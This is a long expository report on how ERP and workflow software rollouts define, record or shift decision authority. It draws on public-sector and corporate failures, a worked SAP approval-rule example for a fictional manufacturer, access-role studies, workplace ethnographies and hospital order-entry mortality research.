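The US Air Force cancelled its Expeditionary Combat Support System, a logistics project, in November 2012 after spending $1 billion. An internal inquiry blamed unclear governance, ineffective change management and constant turnover among leaders, according to Federal Times' *Report details factors behind flameout on $1B Air Force logistics project* (2013). The inquiry team also argued that much of the work could be reused.

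A 2014 Senate investigation was harsher. In *Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations Releases Report on ECSS Program*, Senator John McCain said that the Air Force had no clear idea of what it wanted the system to accomplish, and that weak leadership and cultural resistance to change had made matters worse. Without an agreed purpose, it is hard to settle which unit's practices should give way. But these criticisms are general, and none concerns a particular decision that two offices both claimed.

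Birmingham City Council in England decided in April 2022 to go live with Oracle software for finance and human resources. In a February 2025 report, its external auditors, Grant Thornton, described a culture in which bad news was unwelcome or officers felt uncomfortable passing it on, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Auditors highlight poor oversight and reporting at city council*. They called councillors' oversight and senior officers' ownership of the project "absent or ineffective". The council never effectively remedied fundamental weaknesses in the programme's governance, and high staff turnover exposed them further.

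*Birmingham City Council’s IT chaos as costs soar to £109m* reports that the cost of the council's Oracle Fusion deployment rose from £19 million to about £109 million, and that in June 2023 the cabinet had believed another £46 million would fix the urgent problems. Computing's *Catastrophic Birmingham City Council Oracle Fusion deployment went live* puts the amount already spent higher, at £171 million. The auditors did not expect the council to have a working finance system before 2026.

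Birmingham may also have had a problem with independent review. Computer Weekly reports that from January 2021 one outside firm, Ameo Professional Services, provided both programme management and assurance. The council commissioned a separate report on its suppliers' performance, but the findings are legally privileged, so it is hard to tell whether combining the two jobs did any harm.

### Marathon Oil

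Marathon Oil's SAP system went live on schedule on January 1, 2002, 13 months after work began in earnest. Stapleton and Rezak (2004), in *Change Management Underpins a Successful ERP Implementation at Marathon Oil*, give much of the credit to how the company managed people. The chief executive approved the project, and senior managers visibly supported it throughout. Each business unit's management chose a transition leader, who rated the unit's readiness on more than 25 factors. Near the end, executive management received a report on whether the company was ready to launch. Stapleton and Rezak advise refusing changes once the company has accepted the system's blueprint.

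Phoenix had readiness checklists too, and the departments used them to report serious problems. The lead department turned the checklists into dashboards that rated the departments as ready, and it could not explain to the auditors how it had calculated some of the measures. At Marathon, the project team used the ratings to look for obstacles, and the executives who received the final report could overrule any business unit. A chief executive can settle a dispute between two units over a purchasing procedure, but no one in the Canadian government could settle one over a negotiated pay rule.

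The Marathon account shows that the company had people who could have settled disputes over authority, but it is weak evidence that sponsors did so, because it doesn't describe any such dispute. Stapleton ran change management on the project, and Rezak co-founded a firm that supplied training for it, so both had reasons to emphasize change management and training. Marathon also started with fairly standardized systems and had only about 2,400 SAP users.

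### Were budgets, testing and data to blame?

Clearer authority might have made no difference, because the failures also have more ordinary explanations. IBM's price for Phoenix was C$119 million over the approved budget, the testing was incomplete and the data were poor.

A shortage of money explains why Phoenix lacked so many functions, but not why the executives never asked the Treasury Board for more or why they went ahead without the functions they had cut. A fully informed deputy minister could have postponed the launch, although that would have been difficult by 2016. The lead department said it lacked the money and pay advisers to keep the old system running. Someone would have had to intervene years earlier, probably when IBM gave its price.

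Incomplete testing is a less convincing explanation, because the executives already knew about major defects and had cancelled the pilot over them. More tests would have reported more problems to people who were not acting on the ones they knew about.

Staffing shortages and data errors are stronger alternative explanations for Phoenix's pay problems. Unprocessed requests were piling up at the Miramichi centre before Phoenix launched in 2016 because the centre had too few experienced advisers. In 2024–25, 29% of employees still had an error in their basic or acting pay. Auditors traced roughly two-thirds of the errors they examined to data entry and the rest to delays. A better launch decision would not prevent today's data-entry errors, such as a manager entering the wrong date.

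The main dispute in Birmingham is over what caused the council's effective bankruptcy in 2023. Brackley and Leaver (2024), in *Value for money and accountability*, blame austerity budgets and rising demand for services as well as the Oracle system. Their argument makes the software less important to the council's finances, but it isn't an alternative explanation for why the software failed.

In the Dayforce project, officials have simplified some rules that they control alone, but most of the negotiated rules they want to change are still pending. This suggests that authority matters even when the budget and software are the same. The comparison is imperfect because the negotiated rules may also be harder to simplify, and the Secretariat was slow even to propose changes.

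The choice of cases also biases the evidence toward the authority explanation. Auditors investigate failures and judge them against standards of good management, so they tend to find bad management. A badly governed project that happened to work would rarely get such a report. Good evidence shows that confused or unchecked authority let known problems reach the launch, but money, staffing and data probably caused more of those problems than authority did.

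### Changing the organization or the software

Whoever has the power to settle a conflict can change the organization to fit the software or the software to fit the organization. Goss Gilroy recommends fitting the organization to a commercial product as far as possible and avoiding extensive or risky customization. Stapleton and Rezak agree, because customized code makes later upgrades harder and more expensive. Phoenix had hundreds of customizations, and some kinds of pay still needed manual workarounds. Standard software doesn't guarantee success, though. Birmingham ran into trouble after replacing a heavily customized SAP system with Oracle's cloud product.

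Customizing software can also be cheap compared with negotiating simpler rules. The three Dayforce extensions that the auditors counted would cost about 0.1% of the project's C$4.2 billion preliminary estimate each year. Avoiding that cost would hardly justify a long dispute with 17 unions. A stronger argument for simpler rules is that they leave less to test and less for staff to get wrong. But employees may lose money if a pay rule disappears, and their unions can reasonably ask for something in return.

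It helps to ask what a rule is for and who has the right to change it. Federal employees used to start new jobs on any day of the week, which made pay periods hard to calculate. They now start on a Thursday, and hardly anyone had a reason to defend the old practice. Acting pay, by contrast, is a negotiated entitlement, so the software has to accommodate it unless the negotiators agree on something simpler.

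Northmere's operations director has a similar choice. The standard purchasing software has no step for the scheduler. The director can leave it that way and tell the plant manager to judge urgency himself, or she can add a step in which the scheduler confirms that the part is needed. This step takes some configuration and gives the scheduler a formal role for the first time. Without it, the buyers will probably keep phoning the scheduler.

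## Turning authority into approval rules and permissions

If Northmere's director adds the scheduler's confirmation step, someone has to turn that decision into software settings. "The scheduler confirms urgent orders" is too vague because it leaves open which plants and order values it covers, and who confirms when the scheduler is on holiday. An entry in the delegation schedule needs at least six fields before anyone can configure it.

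| Field | Northmere's entry for urgent orders |
|---|---|
| Type of decision | Purchase of production parts needed urgently |
| Amount | Over $5,000, up to $50,000 |
| Organizational unit | Plant 1 |
| Approver | The scheduler confirms the need, then the plant manager approves |
| Substitute | The deputy scheduler; the manager of Plant 2 |
| Expiry date | December 31, unless the director renews the entry |

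The last two fields matter only when someone is away or has changed jobs, so they are easy to forget. In Shariff's pricing example, an expiry date might have prompted someone to notice that the sales system still named the previous director.

### SAP's release procedure

In SAP's ERP software, an employee who needs something enters a purchase requisition, an internal request that a buyer then converts into a purchase order for the supplier. (At Northmere, the buyer does both.) The release procedure adds an approval between the requisition and the order. According to SAP's *Release w. Classification (PReqs./Ext. Pur. Docs.)*, the procedure is meant to replace handwritten signatures with electronic ones while keeping dual control, the principle that a task needs at least two people.

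SAP's training course *Document Release Procedures* describes how administrators set up approvals for requisitions. They first choose the fields that determine who must approve a requisition, such as its plant or value. They then create release codes, each standing for an approver, and combine codes and conditions into release strategies. A strategy also specifies which codes must come before others and what status the requisition has after each step. Finally, administrators give particular people permission to use each code.

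Northmere would need three strategies. SC is the scheduler's code, PM the plant manager's and FD the finance director's.

| Strategy | Value of the requisition | Urgent? | Codes required |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | Over $5,000, up to $50,000 | No | PM |
| N2 | Over $5,000, up to $50,000 | Yes | SC, then PM |
| N3 | Over $50,000 | Either | FD |

A requisition for $5,000 or less matches no strategy, so the buyer can convert it into an order without approval. When a buyer enters an urgent requisition for a $12,000 bearing, the software assigns strategy N2 and blocks the requisition from becoming an order. The scheduler must enter code SC before the plant manager can enter PM. Once both have entered their codes, the status changes to "released". Either of them can withdraw the approval with the same code until the buyer creates the order, according to SAP's *Releasing Purchase Requisitions*.

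The sequence can be more complex. In an example from SAP's *Release Procedure w/o Classification (Pur. Reqs.)*, any requested item worth more than $10,000 needs five approvals. The project manager, department manager and controller can approve in any order. The cost centre manager can approve only after the project and department managers have, and the chief executive approves last.

With strategy N2, the scheduler's name appears in the event log for the first time. Her refusals will also appear there, but only if buyers enter their requisitions before they talk to her.

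The word "urgent" is harder to turn into a rule than the amounts. The software can check for urgency only if someone fills in a field for it on the requisition. If the buyer fills it in, the buyer decides whether the scheduler's step applies. A buyer in a hurry could leave the field empty, phone the scheduler as before, and send the requisition straight to the plant manager under N1. Northmere could instead treat any part needed within five days as urgent, but that would include routine orders that someone forgot to enter on time.

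Some settings grant authority without appearing to. Administrators can set a percentage by which a requisition's value may change after the release process has started. At 10%, the $12,000 bearing requisition could rise to $13,200 without a new approval, so whoever edits it can commit another $1,200. Northmere's delegation schedule has no field for that percentage, and an IT consultant could easily end up choosing it.

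The strategy also has no field for a substitute or an expiry date. Northmere would have to handle both through the permissions to use each code. SAP allows a group to hold a code, so Northmere could give SC to both the scheduler and her deputy. But the deputy could then confirm orders on any day, and a buyer could choose whichever of the two was more likely to agree.

Approvers do not necessarily see the rule they are applying. SAP shows the release strategy with a blocked requisition but not the criteria that caused the block, because it keeps those in the configuration settings. A plant manager who wants to know why a requisition reached him may have to ask an administrator.

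### A split order and a borrowed role

Say a buyer needs three bearings at $4,000 each and lists them as separate items to avoid waiting for approval. SAP's software can check each item on a requisition separately or check the requisition as a whole. If Northmere checks items, each bearing is below $5,000 and the buyer can order all three. If it checks the whole requisition, the total is $12,000 and the software blocks it. The simpler of SAP's two release procedures, which uses only four criteria, can check only items, so it would let the order through.

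Checking the whole requisition also has a risk, because every item has to meet the criteria. If Northmere also used the plant as a criterion, a requisition with parts for two plants might match no strategy and go through without approval.

Neither setting helps if the buyer enters three requisitions on three different days, because each is a valid $4,000 purchase. To catch them, Northmere has to look across requisitions. For example, it could add up what each buyer orders from each supplier over seven days and list cases where every order is within the buyer's limit but the total is above it. The list would include the bearings, but also a buyer who has good reasons to order small parts from the same supplier every other day, so someone would have to ask why the orders were separate.

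Segregation of duties can also fail without anyone noticing. The manager of Plant 2 goes on leave for two weeks, and an administrator gives the manager's role to the plant's most experienced buyer, who keeps her own role because there is still purchasing to do. She can now enter a $40,000 requisition and release it herself, and the log will show the right code from someone with permission to use it.

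Conflicts arise more often from giving one person two incompatible roles than from designing a bad role, according to Ferroni's *Implementing Segregation of Duties* (2016), an account of a real implementation published by the IT auditors' association ISACA. People changing jobs can also keep their old role alongside the new one for a while to make the handover easier. Software that manages user accounts can detect incompatible roles when an administrator tries to assign them to the same person.

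That check would stop the administrator from giving the buyer the second role, but Plant 2 would still have nobody to approve its orders. The manager of Plant 1 could approve them, or Northmere could apply segregation to each order instead of each person. Ferroni accepts letting two employees both record and authorize transactions, as long as neither does both for the same transaction. The buyer could then release her colleagues' requisitions but not her own. This suits a small plant, though two buyers who approve each other's orders have some reason to be lenient.

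### How roles multiply

Suppose each of Northmere's three plants has four functions that use the purchasing system (buying, receiving, stock control and paying suppliers) and three levels of seniority. That makes 12 combinations of function and level. If every plant needs its own version of each, there are 36 roles, and a fourth plant would add another 12. Someone has to decide what each role may do, check it for conflicts and update it when the work changes.

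Counts from real companies are scarce because companies prefer not to publish details of their security. *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank* (Schaad, Moffett and Jacob, 2001) describes the system at Dresdner Bank, which had 50,659 employees and 1,459 branches. Until 1990, administrators set each employee's access rights by hand in each application. The bank then built a central system in which a role combined an official position, such as group manager, with a job function, such as financial analyst.

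With 65 positions and 368 functions, the bank could have had 23,920 roles. It used about 1,300, because many combinations, such as a secretary who is also a member of the board, do not exist. The system had about 40,000 users, or roughly 31 per role.

The bank also needed fewer roles because it left the branch out of each role's definition. Where location mattered, the application checked the user's organizational unit separately, so a financial adviser could open customer records only at her own branch. A separate version of every role for every branch would have required up to 1,300 × 1,459, or about 1.9 million, roles. Northmere could do the same by defining 12 roles and recording each person's plant separately.

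But the bank's roles left out much of what a delegation schedule contains. The system could not represent a limit such as "may sign contracts up to DM 100,000", and it had no rules for substitutes. When someone was ill, the bank could give a colleague the absent person's role, up to four roles per person. The colleague then had the rights of all those roles at once. Schaad and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to keep duties separate, and that a person who stands in for two others may hold both halves of a divided task.

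The bank was more careful about who could change permissions. The human resources department defined the roles and assigned people to them. Each application's administrator defined its access rights as code numbers, and a second person had to confirm any change. A third group linked roles to applications without knowing what the numbers meant. So no single group could create a role, assign someone to it and give it access rights. Consultants and freelancers were an exception, because the third group created their accounts and assigned their applications.

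Each night, the bank's system copied the latest staff records, so people who left the bank lost their access automatically. Reorganizations took a major administrative effort, and they remain a common weak point. Compact (2013) lists problems with SAP permissions, including failure to update them during reorganizations and responsibilities so unclear that nobody knows who may do what.

### Companies that had to define approval rights

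When a company assigns permissions, it has to decide what each job is allowed to do. *A framework for separation of duties in an SAP R/3 environment* (Little and Best, 2003) starts from this problem. R/3, an earlier version of SAP's ERP software, gave users profiles made up of individual permissions. Little and Best proposed a way to match these profiles to roles in the finance module so that nobody would hold incompatible duties. They refined the framework through case studies, which they say supported its adequacy. This is some evidence that companies can write such rules for accounting work, though it comes from the framework's designers.

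Regulation gave companies another reason to write the rules down. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to report on their controls over financial reporting. Mensching writes in a teaching case that many have disclosed serious weaknesses in segregation of duties. Mundy and Owen (2013), in *The use of an ERP system to facilitate regulatory compliance*, studied a multinational they call Omega, where Owen worked full time. They found that using an ERP system to comply with financial regulation can change people's roles. IT managers, for instance, have to make sure the system meets the regulators' requirements for internal control. Some of the responsibility for who may do what therefore passes to the people who run the software.

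*Internal Control of Financial Reporting With ERP* (Toor, 2023), also published by ISACA, describes a retail group that replaced disconnected older systems with Oracle's ERP software. Before the project, the finance team's duties were poorly separated, the company couldn't monitor who had access to what, and people had tampered with sensitive functions such as opening and closing accounting periods. Managers and internal auditors then defined automated controls, including one that looks for purchase orders created after the supplier's invoice. The internal auditors went from testing samples to covering every transaction, and the external audit fee fell starting in the second year.

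To get these controls, the retail group not only installed ERP but also bought Oracle's separate risk-management product and agreed its testing plans with the external auditors. Toor, who works in IT audit at a KPMG firm, gives no count of violations before and after the change.

Ferroni's account comes closest to showing how setting permissions can uncover an undocumented arrangement. The project compared the permissions employees actually had with the written procedures. A mismatch could mean that an employee had too much access, or that the procedure was out of date and the employee needed the access for the job. The software cannot determine which, so someone has to ask. The project listed more than 80 potential conflicts of duty, along with the other checks the organization used to reduce the risk.

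The broadest evidence comes from Morris's *The Impact of Enterprise Resource Planning (ERP) Systems* (2011), which used companies' Sarbanes-Oxley reports. Companies that had installed ERP between 1994 and 2003 were less likely than similar companies without it to report control weaknesses, whether those weaknesses affected the whole company or particular accounts.

Morris's result fits the vendors' claim that controls built into the software help, but companies that chose ERP may already have been better managed. Reported weaknesses are also a limited measure of decision authority, since Northmere's reliance on the scheduler would not count as one.

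### Does ERP centralize decisions?

Writing down who may approve what could strengthen the people at the top, who can now see more, or the people lower down, who now have a right they can cite. Two well-designed studies appear to have opposite results.

For *Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems as a technology of power* (2002), Sia and colleagues interviewed 23 people and surveyed 260 users at a Singapore hospital that had replaced its administrative software with an ERP system. They asked about empowerment, meaning more discretion for employees, and about "panoptic control", which arises when employees know that others can track their work. The survey found that employees' work had become more visible to managers and colleagues, but found no significant increase in empowerment. Managers had worked to recover power they lost through the new system.

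An earlier paper by the same team, *A Contingency Analysis of Post-Bureaucratic Controls in IT-Related Change* (Tang, Soh and colleagues, 2000), reports preliminary interview results for 28 key users at what appears to be the same hospital. Seventeen described an increase in visibility or tracking, and two described a decrease. Three gave evidence that empowerment had increased, and three gave evidence against an increase.

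The new system did move some decisions to the wards. Previously, wards sent a form to the admissions department and waited for it to process the patient and print identification labels. Now they could admit patients themselves and decide how many labels each patient needed. But the hospital, which had bought the system mainly to avoid the year-2000 computer bug, kept its reporting lines and its 20-year-old department structure. Some employees didn't want to make the added decisions, which they regarded as extra work.

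In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) matched 2006 phone interviews with plant managers to separate data on their firms' software. The matched data covered about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries, and the largest sample had 950 plants. The interviewers asked how much each plant manager could invest without permission from headquarters, and who effectively decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. For the questions about who decided, the highest score meant that the plant manager had "real authority".

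Plant managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in firms that used ERP, and about the same amount less in firms that used an intranet, after allowing for differences in country, industry, size and employees' education. Bloom and colleagues calculate that raising the share of firms with ERP from 34% to about 54% would go with an increase in autonomy of 0.038 standard deviations. A 38% rise in the proportion of employees with degrees would go with a similar increase.

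Their explanation is that a manager can either learn enough to make a decision or ask headquarters. In a simplified version of their model, the kinds of decision that arise at a plant run from the most common to the rarest, and the plant manager learns to handle a share z of them, starting with the most common. Learning costs a for each unit of z. Those kinds of decision make up a proportion F(z) of actual cases, and each remaining case costs h in head-office time. The firm chooses z to minimize

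a·z + h·(1 − F(z)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that F(z) = 2z − z², so the most common half of the kinds of decision accounts for three-quarters of the cases. If a and h are both 1, the firm does best with z = 0.5, and the plant manager refers 25% of cases to headquarters. If ERP halves the cost of learning, a, the best z rises to 0.75 and he refers only about 6%. If an intranet then halves the cost of asking, h, the best z falls back to 0.5 and he again refers 25%.

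Companies that already trusted their plant managers might have been more willing to buy ERP, which would produce the same correlation. To test for this, Bloom and colleagues used distance from SAP's headquarters in Walldorf, Germany. Among domestic firms in continental Europe, a firm twice as far away was about 24% less likely to have ERP, and distance should not otherwise affect how much a plant manager may decide. The result pointed in the same direction, but the estimated effect of SAP's own software was imprecise, at 1.77 standard deviations with a standard error of 1.03. The test is therefore better evidence that ERP increases autonomy than of how much it does so.

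The two studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because they are about different people. Bloom and colleagues measured the division of power between plant managers and headquarters. They also studied how much freedom production workers had, but in relation to design and manufacturing software rather than ERP. The hospital study was about employees who used the system and the managers above them. ERP could give plant managers more freedom from headquarters and also let them see more of what their employees do.

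Northmere could see both effects at once. In the earlier example, the scheduler effectively decided 81% of urgent orders because the plant manager knew the state of the lines for only one in ten. If the new system shows him stock levels and machine failures, and he then knows enough for six in ten, her share falls to 36% under Aghion and Tirole's model, even though nobody has changed the delegation schedule. Headquarters might also raise his limit because his decisions are better informed. A survey like Bloom and colleagues' would then record more autonomy at the plant, although the scheduler would probably say she had lost influence.

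The studies also measured different things. Visibility and discretion can rise together, because a head office that can see what a plant manager buys may be more willing to let him decide what to buy. Tang and colleagues make this argument, and expected discretion to increase where an organization redesigned its work along with its software, as Singapore's prison service was doing. They planned to compare the prison service with the hospital, which had largely transferred its old procedures to the new system. Sia and colleagues began collecting their data only seven months after the hospital's system was in place.

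The hospital also shows how much the effects of software depend on what managers want. The software would have let employees handle a case from beginning to end, but managers kept the departments that prevented it. Bloom and colleagues' averages come from firms whose managers made many different choices of this kind, so they are a poor guide to what will happen at any one company.

### Recording authority or reassigning it

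An approval rule can record who already makes a decision, or it can give the decision to someone else. The settings look the same in both cases. Northmere can tell which a proposed rule does by applying it to last year's orders.

The interviews suggested that the scheduler decided about 96 of the 120 urgent orders. Requiring the plant manager to judge urgency himself would transfer those 96 decisions to him. Requiring the scheduler's confirmation would record her authority over them, but it would also let her veto the other 24, which had not depended on her. Copying the old rule into the new software would neither transfer the 96 decisions nor record her authority over them.

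Recording the scheduler's authority also makes her answerable for orders that used to have only the plant manager's name on them, and it lets the company give her code to someone else. *Enterprise resource planning and the post bureaucratic organization* (Lowe and Locke, 2008) describes a medium-sized organization whose managers replaced their reliance on one key employee with reliance on an ERP system and its vendor. The managers could not get the system working without trusting that employee. Northmere would similarly need the scheduler's help to define "urgent", and she might reasonably wonder what would happen to her job afterwards.

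The next scheduler would also get the code on his first day, whether or not he knew anything about the lines. He would have formal authority over urgent orders, but the buyers might keep phoning his predecessor.

Before the settings go live, the director could therefore mark each entry in the schedule as recorded or reassigned. She needs to ask the buyers and the plant manager whether they accept the scheduler's veto on the 24 orders, and ask the scheduler whether she is willing to have her name on the 96.

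## Handling the cases the rules do not cover

Even if everyone at Northmere accepts the scheduler's new step, some orders won't fit it. A pump controller might fail at 2 a.m., when neither the scheduler nor her deputy is at work, or a supplier might offer to hold the last bearing in stock for one hour. Employees who face these exceptions have to act before anyone can change the rule. Careful drafting reduces the number of exceptions but doesn't eliminate them, because written procedures depend on judgement that they don't record.

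### The missing invoice page

*Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) draws on conversations recorded in a large corporation's accounting office for a study completed in 1979. The office had a simple procedure for paying suppliers. A clerk filed a copy of the purchase order, added the receiving department's list of what had arrived, matched both to the supplier's invoice, checked the prices, quantities and tax, and arranged payment.

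A supplier sent an overdue invoice for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order and told the clerk it was the last invoice for the order. The clerk couldn't find the purchase order. The receiving record showed all eight items had arrived, but the invoices in the paid file mentioned only items 3 and 8. Either the company still owed money for items 1, 2, 4 and 5, or it had paid for them and the file was incomplete.

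The clerk and her supervisor went through the files together until she noticed that the invoice for item 8 was a second page. The tax on it, $117, was far too high for the three units it listed at $156. The missing first page must have covered items 1, 2, 4 and 5, which meant the company had already paid for them. The supervisor told her to phone the supplier, promise payment for items 6 and 7, and ask for the first page in return.

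The procedure has no step for using the tax to deduce that a page is missing. Suchman argues that procedures like this one specify what the result should be more than how to reach it. Employees work out what the procedure requires in each case, and they often complete the record after acting. Producing an orderly record is how they make themselves accountable to the procedure, so she doesn't consider this faking. But the completed file would show an ordinary payment and no trace of the search.

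If designers treat the written procedure as a full description of the work, they will build software that accepts matching documents and leaves the clerk to do the matching somewhere else. Suchman wanted software that would help with the search. She offered her single case as suggestive. But Fikes and Henderson (1980), AI researchers at the same Xerox laboratory, had also argued that carrying out an office procedure, unlike running a computer program, often takes planning and problem solving.

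### Suchman and Winograd on explicit commitments

Suchman later criticized the Coordinator, a message system based on the ideas of the computer scientist Terry Winograd and his colleague Fernando Flores. Its users labelled each message by its purpose, such as a request or a promise, and the system tracked what people had committed to and by when. In *Do Categories Have Politics?*, Suchman (1993) argued that the labels were a form of discipline because they replaced employees' own ways of describing their dealings with fixed categories and left a record that others could use to hold them to account.

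She also quoted an admission by Flores, Winograd and colleagues that the Coordinator had been most successful where people already knew what authority they had. Such software may therefore work less well for companies that hope it will clarify authority.

Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied with the example of his grandfather's business. His grandfather paid for purchases with money from his pocket and put customers' payments back into it. This worked with an employee or two, but as the business grew he needed systematic records, partly for the tax authorities. Winograd argued that bookkeeping lets people coordinate when they are too far apart to settle ambiguities in person, and that explicit requests and promises do the same for other work.

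Winograd accepted several of Suchman's points as conditions for using such a system well. Explicit structure suits some kinds of work better than others, and had been much more successful in managing engineering changes at a large manufacturer than among researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. The people who do the work have to help describe it, and nobody should assume that the description captures everything that matters to them.

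In her rejoinder, *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) wrote that she had never denied that general rules can be useful. She asked who produces them and whose interests they represent, and she thought the Coordinator presented managers' concerns as everyone's.

Both arguments apply to Northmere. Once the scheduler's confirmation is in the system, the finance director can rely on it without knowing her or phoning the plant, as Winograd would expect. But if the finance department alone defines "urgent", the scheduler will have to fit her judgement into categories that suit the department's reports. The exchange is weak evidence of how well such software works, because Winograd was defending his own system and Suchman based her critique on his and Flores's writings rather than on watching people use the system.

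### A print shop that could not drop its workflow system

In *Workflow From Within and Without*, Bowers, Button and Sharrock (1995) observed people using a workflow system at three sites where a British printing company had taken over a government department's printing. The contract required the company to record work on the shop floor as it happened, and the department could inspect the resulting reports at monthly meetings.

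Under the system, an office worker had to register each job and list its steps before anyone could record work on it. Operators then used keypads near their machines to record when they started and finished each step, and what materials they used and wasted. Each step could have only one operator, and each operator could work on only one step at a time.

The printers kept work moving by breaking this pattern. They started urgent and regular jobs before the order form arrived, so there was no job number to enter yet. While a machine ran off thousands of copies, its operator scanned the next few jobs. Colleagues refilled each other's paper trays and took over machines at lunchtime. At one northern site, operators could see through a window whether Mary, who served the public counter, had time to spare, and sometimes passed her a job with just a look and a nod.

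The system could not record most of this accurately. An operator who took over a job at lunchtime had to pose as the colleague who had started it. If three people shared a job, they had to agree on which one to record as having done the work, and the other two might appear idle. Recording a two-copy job took about as long as recording a 20,000-copy job, so the keypads slowed small jobs the most.

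In London, the staff used the system's existing functions to get around its limits. One let them enter overlapping work afterwards as a "labour charge". Another grouped small jobs and divided the total materials equally, so a job printed entirely on white paper could be recorded as using 0.09 sheets of blue. The staff had worked overtime every week since the contract began. They had cleared their in-trays during the working day only once in six months, after the system had been down for three days.

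Operators at the northern sites did not use the keypads. They wrote what they had done on the paper slip that travelled with each job, and one administrator typed everything in at the end of the day or the next morning. The company could still justify its charges to the department, but it gave up live tracking. The printers also kept their authority to decide who did what next, without any record of it in the system. An analyst who had only the event log could easily mistake the administrator's reconstruction for a record of the work as it happened.

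The department had a legitimate interest in knowing what it was paying for, and Bowers and colleagues suggest that such a system could be reasonable if the company allowed for the extra work when it bid for the contract. They also point out that the system never directly controlled the machines, so the printers could do a job first and account for it later.

### When staff cannot act until someone enters an order

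Computerized order entry in hospitals can take that freedom away. Physicians enter drug and test orders into the system, and other staff act on them. Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh installed a commercial system over six days, hoping to reduce errors and deaths.

Joseph Carcillo, a critical care physician interviewed in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006), said that before computerized physician order entry (CPOE), a bedside nurse could go to an automated drug cabinet and prepare a drug immediately. Afterwards, physicians could get the drug only by entering an order, which could take 10 to 20 clicks for a child arriving in intensive care. While a pharmacist was working on one order, the physician could not enter another for the same child.

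2 Minute Medicine's *Computerized order entry system associated with increased pediatric mortality* reports that the hospital had also moved all drugs to the pharmacy and that physicians could not enter orders until a child arrived. Physicians still decided on treatment, but nurses and pharmacists could no longer begin preparing a drug before the order was in the system, so they could not start while the child was still travelling.

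*Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) compared death rates before and after the rollout among children transferred from other hospitals. In the 13 months before, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.80%). In the five months after, 36 of 548 died (6.57%). At the earlier rate, about 15 would have died. Adjusted for other factors related to mortality, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the rollout (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

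The difference is large, but comparing one hospital before and after a change can't show that the order requirement caused it. The follow-up was short and covered only transferred children. Its October-to-March timing could also have skewed the result, although a comparison of matching five-month periods supported it, according to MDedge, a medical news site. More seriously, the hospital changed its software, the location of its drugs and the timing of orders together. Carcillo's account of the delays is plausible, but the mortality figures can't show how much each change contributed.

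A children's hospital in Seattle introduced order entry in 2003, after learning from Pittsburgh's experience. Its staff prepared standard order sets to save time, encouraged physicians and nurses to talk face to face, and kept a way to obtain drugs outside the system in emergencies, according to *Computerized provider order entry implementation*, a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site.

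In *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006) found no increase in deaths in the hospital's paediatric intensive care unit after it introduced computerized order entry. Mortality was 4.22% in the 13 months before the introduction and 3.46% in the 13 months after. Among transferred children, it fell from 9.6% to 6.29%. Neither fall was statistically significant, and the study included only 284 transferred children, so the researchers could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

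Stanford's children's hospital also drew on the experience of hospitals that had installed the same vendor's system. A study led by Christopher Longhurst reported in 2010 that mortality at the Stanford hospital had fallen and stayed lower, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety*. The study estimated the fall at 20%, with a confidence interval from under 1% to 40%. Stanford Children's Health's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality Associated With Physician Order Entry System* describes the result as a statistical correlation. Other improvements in care during the eight-year study could have contributed.

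In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006), seven experts who reviewed the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies called them "almost non-comparable" because they differed in research design and in how the hospitals introduced the software. The comparison does show that a hospital can require staff to enter orders for ordinary treatment in the software without a measurable rise in deaths, but because of these differences it doesn't prove that Seattle's emergency route saved lives.

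The results of a rollout also depend on the system it replaces. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system on the outcome of critically ill adult patients* found no benefit from the software in an intensive care unit that already had well-established paper order sets. The researchers suggest that the same software would look much better in a hospital with a poor paper system.

### Who gained and lost power

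Ash, Sittig and colleagues looked more generally at what order entry had changed in *The Extent and Importance of Unintended Consequences Related to Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2007). In earlier fieldwork at five hospitals, they had found that physicians often lost power or autonomy, while nurses, IT specialists and administrators gained it. One reason was that the software enforced particular clinical practices through fields physicians had to fill in.

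The team then phoned representatives of 176 US hospitals that used order entry. Of those who answered the question about shifts in power, about 36% had noticed none, 29% had noticed one but considered it less important, and 36% rated it moderately to very important. Changes in workflow concerned more respondents, and 88% gave them one of the higher ratings.

The survey relied on each hospital's representative to notice and report a shift in power. A representative who helped run the system might not know that a ward nurse had lost an informal way to speed up treatment. What happened in Pittsburgh is also consistent with nurses gaining power elsewhere. A system can make physicians more dependent on rules that nurses help enforce and still stop a nurse from preparing a drug at the bedside.

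*How do stakeholders experience the adoption of electronic prescribing systems in hospitals?*, a review of qualitative studies, reports that electronic prescribing could create or reveal gaps between policy and practice. Some hospitals changed the software and others changed the policy. In some cases, they made a workaround official temporarily, which gave them a chance to decide whether to make it permanent.

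### Four ways to handle an exception

An organization can write a rule for an exception, send it to a named person, let staff override the rule in an emergency and review the decision afterwards, or leave all decisions of that kind to people. The choice depends on how often the case occurs, how much harm a delay would do, and whether anyone can describe in advance what a good decision would be.

Written rules work best for recurring cases that experienced employees already settle the same way. At the print shop, for example, a rule allowing temporary job numbers might have let operators record regular work they started early. But each new rule needs testing and maintenance and may create exceptions of its own, so it makes little sense to write one for a case that comes up twice a year.

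If a case is rare and can wait, a named person can handle it. That person needs the knowledge and records to decide, as well as the formal authority. Suchman's clerk could solve the invoice problem because she had the files, a supervisor who knew the work, and a supplier she could phone. If the software had sent the invoice to a senior manager with an "approve" button, he would probably have had to ask the clerk. The named person also needs a substitute.

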